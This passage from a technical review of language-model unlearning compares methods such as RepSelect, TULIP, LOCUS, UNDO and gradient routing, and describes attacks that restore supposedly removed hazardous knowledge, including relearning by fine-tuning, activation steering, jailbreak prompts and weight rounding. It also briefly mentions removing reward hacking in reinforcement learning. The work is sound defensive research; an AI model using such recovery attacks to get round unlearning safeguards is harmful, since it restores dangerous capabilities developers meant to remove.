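| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Relearning on other WMDP biology facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
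| Relearning on general biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Relearning on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

Sondej and colleagues also tried two attacks designed against RepSelect. The first applied RepSelect's filter to the relearning updates, to concentrate them where the edit was. This raised the probability from 1.7 to 2.3 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for ordinary relearning in the same experiment. The second removed the top 512 directions from its updates and reached 2.7 percent. Knowing where the edit was did not help these attackers, which is expected if learning is slow in those directions. Larger steps did not recover more, and the largest ones destroyed the model.

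NPO had removed very little knowledge before the attacks, so the table mainly compares how much each method removes for a given amount of damage. The gap remained when the damage limit was 30 times as high. RepSelect's probability after relearning then fell to 0.5 percent, while every other method stayed above 11 percent, but RepSelect's MMLU accuracy also fell from 71 to 49 percent.

Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect lowered the answer probability after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival. The reduction was sometimes small in absolute terms, such as about 13 percent of the original model's probability for responses that encourage cruelty to animals. There is no retain-only model for knowledge from pretraining, so nobody knows how low the probability should be. RepSelect also did better when the models wrote freely after relearning. Its model's answers overlapped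 with the right ones by 16.9 percent, compared with 28.3 percent for the original model and 25.2 percent for the best rival.

#### Whether the attack was needed

Without the filter, gradient ascent barely unlearned anything before reaching the damage limit. In another experiment, the researchers confined the update to one band of directions at a time. Lower-variance bands generally produced more forgetting and lost less of it to relearning. This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters, although the last band, which covers every direction beyond the top 1,024, contains more directions than all the others combined.

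There is much weaker evidence that a developer needs an attack to choose the directions. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a version that takes them from the retain set instead of the forget set, and weakens them by the squares of their strengths. In tests on all three models, it did better than the corresponding forget-set version on three datasets and stayed within 0.8 points of it on WMDP. The reasoning behind it doesn't involve an attacker. To get the most forgetting for a given effect on retained text, it avoids directions that the retained text uses heavily.

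The adapter in step 1 gives a better reason to use an attack. Training it on the forget set is a small relearning attack, except that the model has not yet been through unlearning. Leaving it out made no difference on WMDP, where the model expresses the knowledge without prompting. On facts about famous people, flattery and cruelty to animals, leaving it out reduced the gain by 14 to 66 percent. The adapter also replaced about half of the top 50 gradient directions, so the edit acted on a noticeably different part of the model's computation. A developer could try the same on an unlearned model by making it relearn the fact and computing a second edit while it expresses that fact.

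### Choosing a layer for each token

*TULIP* bases its diagnosis on patching. The researchers trained one Llama-3.1-8B model on all of TOFU and another, the retain-only model, on TOFU without 5 percent of its authors. They then ran the retain-only model on questions about those authors and replaced its state at the last token with the first model's state from the same layer. The retain-only model predicted 61 percent of the answers' tokens without patching, since many are ordinary words or easy guesses, and all of them with patching.

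Perfect accuracy is expected here, because a patch at the last layer transfers a finished answer. The useful measurement is the earliest layer where the patch works and continues to work at every later layer. *TULIP* calls this the *formation–readout boundary*. It varied widely between tokens. For instance, the first token of "Turku" might be ready after layer 18 for one question and after layer 27 for another.

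As with other patching results, the boundary shows when the answer has reached the last token, not where the model stores the fact.

To avoid needing a retain-only model, the method estimates the boundary from the original model with the logit lens. It takes the earliest layer from which the right token is the lens's first choice at that layer and all later ones. If h is the normalized state at that layer and w is the right token's row in the output matrix, the unlearning loss is

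(h · w)² / (‖h‖² ‖w‖²).

This is the squared cosine of the angle between h and w, and it is zero when h has no component along w. Only the layers up to the boundary receive gradients from this loss, so training can change both the storage and the early part of the readout. A second term keeps the activations on the retain set close to the original model's at every layer.

The loss removes what the logit lens can decode, but Lee and colleagues' comparison of the lens with patching showed that the model may retain more than that. *TULIP* could minimize its loss by moving the answer into a form that neither the lens nor the model's later layers can decode. A little fine-tuning might then enable those layers to decode it. The main experiments tested paraphrases and quantization but not relearning, so they don't show whether this happens.

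On the 5 percent forget set, *TULIP*'s forget quality was 0.89, compared with 0.54 for LUNAR, the next best. On the 10 percent set it was 0.72, and no other method exceeded 0.16. *TULIP*'s utility matched the retain-only model's in both cases. Its advantage was less consistent in smaller models. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the 10 percent set, LUNAR scored 0.37 and *TULIP* 0.16.

On WMDP, *TULIP* lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 42.7 to 26.7 percent with almost no loss on MMLU. Accuracy on biology questions fell from 64.7 to 37.0 percent, but MMLU dropped by 6 points. *TULIP* did better than RMU, but the comparison probably understates what RMU can do, because biology accuracy after RMU was 45.2 percent, well above the 31.2 percent that Li and colleagues reported for the same model.

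Forget quality on the 5 percent set stayed high for paraphrased questions (0.81) and after rounding to 8 bits (0.92), but fell to 0.30 at 4 bits. The researchers suspect that an edit along a single direction is too localized to survive coarse rounding. Forget quality would also fall if rounding damaged the model's answers in some other way, so the drop doesn't prove that the facts came back.

#### Testing the choice of layer

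The researchers applied the same loss at one fixed layer for every token. The best fixed layer, near the top of the model, gave lower forget quality than separate layers did. Moving every token's layer up or down from its estimated boundary also made the result worse. Finally, they applied other methods' losses at *TULIP*'s layers:

| Loss | Utility, usual → at *TULIP*'s layers | Forget quality, usual → at *TULIP*'s layers |
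|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.942 → 0.937 | 0.088 → 0.394 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 → 0.940 | 0.003 → 0.112 |
| NPO | 0.859 → 0.945 | 0.394 → 0.545 |
| Gradient difference | 0.797 → 0.944 | below 0.001 in both cases |

Each figure comes from a single run. NPO's forget quality had a standard deviation of 0.17 between runs, so its gain could be due to chance. The gains in utility are more convincing, and probably come from not editing the upper layers.

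These tests show that the layer matters, but not why. Moving the loss to a different layer also changes how many layers receive its gradients. The boundary also suits this particular loss almost by design, because the state first becomes clearly aligned with the right token there. A better control would shuffle the estimated layers among the tokens, so that the model trains at the same mix of depths but each token usually has the wrong one. If forget quality stayed the same, the benefit would not come from matching each token to its own boundary.

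### Choosing modules, directions and weights

The most elaborate method is LOCUS, from *Where, What, and How to Forget*, which narrows the edit in three stages. It starts by pairing each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, written in much the same way. Both questions go through the original model. The score s is the model's logit for the right option minus the average logit for the others. For each part of the model, LOCUS then measures two effects:

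- *Necessity* is how far s falls on the hazardous question when that part receives its activation from the harmless question.
- *Sufficiency* is how far s rises on the harmless question when that part receives its activation from the hazardous one.

Patching in both directions should help when two parts can replace each other or when both are needed. But the sufficiency score is hard to interpret if the harmless question has a different right answer. LOCUS adds the two scores and keeps the top fifth of the layers, then the top fifth of the attention and MLP blocks in those layers, and then the top fifth of the weight matrices in those blocks.

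In the second stage, it subtracts the harmless question's activations from the hazardous one's at the input to each chosen matrix. The principal directions of these differences form the *contrast subspace*. LOCUS removes from it whatever overlaps with the main directions of retained text. If the columns of Q are the directions that remain, it changes the matrix W to

W(I − λQQᵀ),

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the matrix ignores those directions completely, so this is direction ablation built into the weights. The third stage trains the model for 100 steps to forget, updating only about 1 percent of the weights in the chosen matrices. LOCUS picks these weights by multiplying each one by its gradient, and it removes from each update the directions that affect the retain set most.

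The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. WMDP accuracy is an average over biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and utility is a percentage of the original model's performance on five general benchmarks.

| Method | WMDP accuracy | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 39.8% | 87.4% |
| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Editing activations | 42.9% | 94.0% |
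| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% |

LOCUS made the model forget slightly more than the other methods did, with less damage, and the results for Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini were similar. Even before any attack, though, accuracy was still 14 points above guessing, which is more than a third of the model's original margin.

#### How concentrated the effects are

In Qwen3-8B, the top 20 percent of modules accounted for about 58 percent of the total patching effect, and the top 40 percent for about 79 percent. The shares were 51 and 74 percent for Gemma, and 47 and 70 percent for Phi. The paper describes the effect as concentrated, but with a long tail.

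Ranking modules by their measured effects always makes the top group look important, because the effects vary. If the effects followed an exponential distribution, which has no separate group of important modules, the top 20 percent of modules would account for 52 percent of the total effect and the top 40 percent for 77 percent. The measured figures are close to these and are consistent with some modules mattering much more than others, but they don't provide a natural cutoff for choosing which modules to edit.

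The paper also reports an overlap of 0.19 to 0.32 between the contrast subspace and the directions used by retained text, where 1 is complete overlap, and describes this as partial separation. Retained text could use up to 64 of the 4,096 directions in Qwen3-8B, so the expected overlap with random directions would be at most 64/4,096, or about 0.016. The directions for hazardous questions therefore overlap with those for ordinary text much more than random directions would, which helps explain why stronger forgetting still causes damage.

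The paired questions share a topic and differ in whether they are hazardous, so the subspace may partly represent how the model detects dangerous questions. Removing that would not necessarily remove the knowledge needed to answer them. The patching scores have a similar limitation because they measure effects on the final answer. This method, output tracing, often led to weaker edits than fact lookup did in experiments by Guo and colleagues.

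#### Recovery and the missing control

To test recovery, the researchers started every method from about 40 percent accuracy on WMDP, then steered the models' activations or briefly retrained them on the forgotten subject. LOCUS recovered more slowly than the others under strong steering and later in retraining, but its accuracy still rose substantially, so the paper claims only that LOCUS delays recovery.

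The main experiments don't show that the patching results were responsible for the delay. When the researchers raised the share of selected weights that LOCUS could change from 0.1 to 1 percent, WMDP accuracy fell from 53.7 to 41.2 percent. Raising the share to 5 percent lowered accuracy by only another 2.4 points, while utility fell by 4.3 points. A small edit can therefore produce most of the drop in accuracy, but any small edit might have done so. Another comparison turned off the protection for retained text. At about 43 percent WMDP accuracy, this lowered utility from 95.7 to 94.8 percent, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

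LOCUS still needs a control that runs all three stages on randomly chosen matrices with the same number of editable weights. In Qian and colleagues' TOFU experiments, a random choice of weights beat most selection methods, so it is hard to assume that the patched locations would do better than random ones. Until someone runs this control, LOCUS's slower recovery could just as well come from removing the contrast directions or from limiting how many weights can change.

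## Attacking the edited model again

Suppose relearning brought back "Turku", the weight changes pointed to layers 5 to 8, and the developer edited those layers until the same relearning no longer worked. This is weak evidence that the fact was erased, because the developer chose the edit to stop this attack. The edit may block only this attack, and training on other text, adding a steering vector or rewording the prompt might still recover the fact.

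### A test protocol

A fair test uses attacks that played no part in choosing the edit.

1. Before locating anything, split both the forgotten facts and the attacks into two groups, and use only the first group of each to choose the edit. Hold back whole kinds of attack, because similar attacks tend to succeed on the same models, as Che and colleagues found.
2. Make a control edit elsewhere in the model, with the same loss and the same number of weights.
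3. Run the held-back attacks on both edited models, with several learning rates and lengths of training. Let somebody who knows where the edit is design one of them, as Sondej and colleagues did for RepSelect.
4. Run the same attacks on a retain-only model.
5. Measure general ability and knowledge of neighbouring topics before and after each attack.
6. If the results lead to another edit, test the next version with new attacks.

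Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, offer a good example of how to do the third and fourth steps. They fine-tuned each model on the forget set at several learning rates and, for each number of steps, reported the rate that recovered the most. A rate too low makes any model look robust, and one too high can ruin the model before it recovers anything. They compared methods after 40 steps and after 500. Sharpness-aware minimization and another method designed to resist relearning did noticeably worse under the stronger attacks. For WMDP, they used seven attack scenarios that varied the training data, the question format, the learning rate and disturbances to the model.

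Recovery is often partial, as it was after LOCUS, so a graded score is more useful than a pass or fail. Lee, Foote and colleagues use

robustness = (P_edited − P_unlearned) / (P_retain-only − P_unlearned),

where each P is performance on the forgotten material after the same attack. If the attack raises an ordinary unlearned model to 70 percent, the edited model to 40 and the retain-only model to 25, the score is (40 − 70) / (25 − 70), or about 0.67. A score above 1 means that the edited model learned less than one that never had the knowledge, which is more likely to be damage than unusually thorough erasure.

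### When a destroyed model looks robust

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* shows how easily an evaluator could mistake such damage for success. Its main measure, CoFi (concept Fisher), tracks how unlearning changes the Fisher information of each weight on a given text, the same squared sensitivity that Xu and colleagues measured. If F is the list of these values for all the attention and MLP matrices, the CoFi shift is

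100 · ‖F_original − F_unlearned‖ / ‖F_original‖.

The researchers compute it separately for the forget set, for neighbouring text that the model should still know, and for general text from Wikipedia. They then sort the models into four classes:

- *No-op*: every shift is below 1.5 percent.
- *Globally destructive*: the shift on general text is above 1 percent and at least three quarters as large as the larger of the other two.
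- *Partially localized*: the shift is larger on the forget set than on neighbouring text.
- *Collateral dominant*: the shift on neighbouring text is at least as large as on the forget set.

They unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B with different methods, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 50 forget-set documents. The table combines the two middle classes.

| Class | Shift on the forget set | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained, in points |
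|---|---|---|---|
| No-op (3 models) | up to 0.08% | up to 0.93% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Partially localized or collateral dominant (5) | 6.1 to 7.6% | 0.2 to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Globally destructive (3) | 2.8 to 14.2% | 11.4 to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The destroyed models include those unlearned by gradient ascent and gradient difference. Their accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell by more than half, and their perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts it, rose a hundredfold or more. Their accuracy on the forgotten questions fell to about chance and stayed there after the attack. That result alone would look like ideal unlearning, but the models recovered little because they had lost most of their general ability. The attack was also short, with only about 65 steps over five passes at four documents per step, and it used a learning rate the researchers call conservative.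 A longer attack might have repaired the models and brought back some of the knowledge too, so the low recovery isn't evidence of erasure.

Across the 11 models, the CoFi shift on the forget set had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained. This overstates how useful the shift is for predicting recovery, because the no-op models had forgotten almost nothing and so had almost nothing to regain. Among the five models in the middle row, the shifts were similar but the recoveries differed fivefold.

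Much of that difference probably comes from how much accuracy each model had lost. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 55 percent, to about chance, so the original model must have scored about 56 percent. By that estimate, RMU lowered accuracy by 27 points and a variant called Adaptive-RMU lowered it by 30. The two models regained 27.4 and 30.2 points, essentially all they had lost. Reporting the share of the loss that an attack restores would make such comparisons clearer.

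The shift on general text identifies the collapsed models, but perplexity and a general exam also do this and require less computation. The shift on neighbouring text reveals a change that a standard forget-and-retain test misses. For a model trained to prefer other answers, the shift was 17.8 percent on neighbouring text and 7.6 percent on the forget set, although accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell by only 6.6 percent. The researchers can't tell whether this reflects hidden damage or a harmless change. They also caution that the measure doesn't validate any inferred location of the knowledge.

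### Whether repeated rounds help

If an edited model fails the test, the developer could locate the surviving knowledge and edit again. Three methods work in repeated steps, but none of them looks for a new location at each step.

#### Adding layers from a fixed list

The layer-selective method of Ranjan and colleagues comes closest. It scores each layer by the size of the forget-set gradient divided by the size of the retain-set gradient, and trains only the layers with the highest scores. If the model still reproduces too much of the forgotten text, the method adds the next-ranked layer and continues. But it ranks the layers only once, using the original model, so later rounds enlarge the edit without using any information about what survived the earlier ones. The researchers prove that adding a layer can't worsen the best available update, but this is also true of a layer chosen at random.

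In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the verbatim score was 58.0 before unlearning. Editing one layer lowered it to 23.5, editing four lowered it to 14.2, and editing eight lowered it to 13.0. Editing twelve layers gave 12.8, only slightly lower than eight. Editing the first four layers instead left the score at 48.0 and did more damage to retained knowledge. Location mattered here, although four random layers would be a fairer control than the first four.

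The later tests used attacks that had not guided the choice of layers. Jailbreak prompts recovered 11.6 percent of the forgotten answers from the edited model, compared with 16.5 percent for SURE combined with NPO. But rounding the weights to 4 bits removed this advantage, raising the edited model's verbatim score from 12.4 to 24.4 and that of SURE with NPO from 16.0 to 24.2. Fine-tuning would be a harder test than either attack.

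#### Building several blocks

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suspected that ordinary unlearning installs one shared block, so that relearning a few facts unblocks the rest. Their method tries to create several blocks. It splits the forgotten facts at random into groups, for example A, B and C, and proceeds in stages:

1. Forget A and keep B and C.
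2. Forget A and B and keep C.
3. Forget all three.

The first stage can't use a block that covers everything, because the model still has to answer questions about B and C. If that first block survives the later stages, relearning C should remove only the last block and leave A hidden.

The method never searches for a location, but the researchers later looked for the source of the resistance in a one-layer toy transformer. Relearning one group raised accuracy on the other from about 33 to 76 percent after ordinary unlearning, but only to 51 percent after layered unlearning. Moving the layered model's attention weights into the ordinary model gave it nearly the same resistance, while moving the input and output embeddings hardly helped. The researchers leave the explanation to future work.

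They also applied the method to WMDP knowledge in Zephyr-7B. They retrained the model on one group at a time, using either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text on the subject, and tested it on the other two groups. The next table shows the average accuracy over the six combinations, in percent.

| Unlearning method | After relearning from questions | After relearning from text |
|---|---|---|
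| RMU | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| Layered RMU | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| SimNPO | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Layered SimNPO | 41.8 | 41.7 |

With RMU, the average gain is 4 points against the attack using questions but less than 1 against the attack using text. With SimNPO, the gain is 9 points against both. The results for RMU also depend strongly on order, which the averages don't show. After relearning group C from questions, the model scored 26 percent on group A with the layered version and 43 percent with the ordinary one. After relearning A, however, it scored 50 percent on C with the layered version and 45 percent with the ordinary one, so an attacker who has the first group can do better against the layered version.

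More groups would mean more distinctions for the model to learn, since k groups form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Three groups form 3 pairs, and ten form 45. The method also needs more computation and careful tuning at every stage. The researchers didn't test relearning on unrelated data.

#### Training for slow relearning

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, try to make a model slow to relearn. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and add up its excess error over K steps:

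delay = Σ (error after t steps − lowest achievable error), for t from 0 to K.

Excess errors of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to a delay of 1.5, while 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 2.6. A model that starts with a larger error also gets a higher delay, even if it learns just as fast.

For a convex loss and gradient descent with suitable steps, they show that the delay is at most

(λ_max / λ_min) · (current loss − lowest achievable loss),

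where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss on the forget set. Their method tries to increase both factors. At each step, it changes the weights to

αθ + (1 − α) · random weights − η · g_retain + cη · g_forget,

where g_retain and g_forget are the gradients of the loss on the two sets, and η and c control the step sizes. The random weights affect the whole network, so the method never locates anything. Raising an upper limit on the delay also doesn't guarantee that the delay itself will rise.

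The method produced high delays on image classifiers attacked with gradient descent, while keeping accuracy close to that of a retrained model. A competing method, SalUn, also produced a high delay, but in one experiment its accuracy on retained images was 57 percent, compared with 93 percent for the retrained model. Here too, the high delay could reflect damage to the model rather than robustness.

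The result changed when Tran and Woo used unlearning to stop Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from producing nude images, then attacked it by fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer. Adding both gradient ascent and random weights to two existing methods reduced the number of nude images before the attack. But the models also relearned faster, with the delay falling from 538 to 517 for one method and from 530 to 507 for the other. Tran and Woo attribute this to Adam. The theory behind their method assumes gradient descent, and the method's benefit didn't carry over to a different optimizer, even though the attack was still fine-tuning.

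### Removing knowledge without a map

Finding where a model stores knowledge is worthwhile only if it lets us remove that knowledge more reliably or more efficiently than methods that skip this step. Some of the most durable results so far come from copying a model's behaviour into new weights, or from deciding before training where the knowledge will be stored.

#### Distilling into partly randomized weights

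Lee, Foote and colleagues first showed that a model can imitate a retain-only model almost perfectly and still relearn quickly. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a retain-only model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the retain-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster. A randomly initialized network trained on the same outputs learned Korean at about the same rate as the retain-only model. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills.

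The matched model's advantage must have come from its old weights, so the researchers tried discarding them. They unlearned a model by an ordinary method, then trained a new network to copy its outputs. The copy relearned much more slowly, as Kodama and colleagues also found with their small distilled networks. But a copy can reproduce the faults of the original. On arithmetic, copying an RMU model worked less well, probably because that model had kept more of the skill it was meant to forget and lost more of its other skills.

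Training a fresh network is expensive, so their full method, UNDO, starts from partly randomized weights:

θ_start = (1 − α)θᵤ + αβN,

where θᵤ is the unlearned model, N is a set of random starting weights, and α and β control the mixture. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40 percent of its value and gains 6 percent of a random one. Training then continues until the copy reaches 95 percent of the unlearned model's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger α makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retain-only model. It used 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed to retrain and required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

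On WMDP, UNDO made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to attack but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining. They also used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise.

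UNDO shows that lasting removal doesn't require knowing where the knowledge is stored, at least in small models. An accurate location could still reduce the computation needed, because a developer could randomize only the weights that hold the fact and would have less to repair. A developer could directly test a location found by a recovery attack by randomizing those weights in one copy of the model and an equal number elsewhere in another, repairing both by distillation, and comparing how fast they relearn the fact.

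#### Confining knowledge during training

*Gradient routing* assigns the unwanted knowledge to chosen parts of a network during training so that the developer can delete those parts afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a 28-million-parameter transformer, deleting the chosen parts, briefly repairing the model, and then retraining it on 64 forget-set examples. After a correction for general damage to the model, the method resisted relearning about as well as RMU. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but leaving the unwanted data out of training worked best.

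Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, confine the knowledge more strictly. They reserve some attention heads and MLP units in every layer and treat the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved weights.
- For some of the text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole model normally.

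After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They tested the method by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removing its knowledge of biology. They then measured how much biology text each model had to be trained on before it predicted biology text as well as a model with nothing removed.

| Method | Biology text needed, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|
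| RMU | 13 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 |
| Reserved weights | 92 |

The model with reserved weights had to learn biology almost from scratch, as the filtered models did. The method needed 6 percent more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects.

It also works better than filtering when some of the unwanted text is unlabelled. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, though it could have changed any weights. At every error rate above zero, less Spanish remained than after filtering, although the model was somewhat worse at English. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these models are all very small.

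*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method trains two adapters, one for behaviour to keep and one for behaviour to remove. When it detects an unintended behaviour, it blocks the update to the first adapter and doubles the update to the second, which keeps the total training pressure about the same. It targets behaviours, such as unwanted ways of earning reward, rather than stored facts.

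Gradient routing supports the idea that location matters, because deleting a known set of weights can leave a model that relearns about as slowly as one that never had the knowledge. But with gradient routing, the developer chooses those weights in advance and trains the rest of the model to work without them. Nobody has done either for the weights that hold a fact in an ordinary model.
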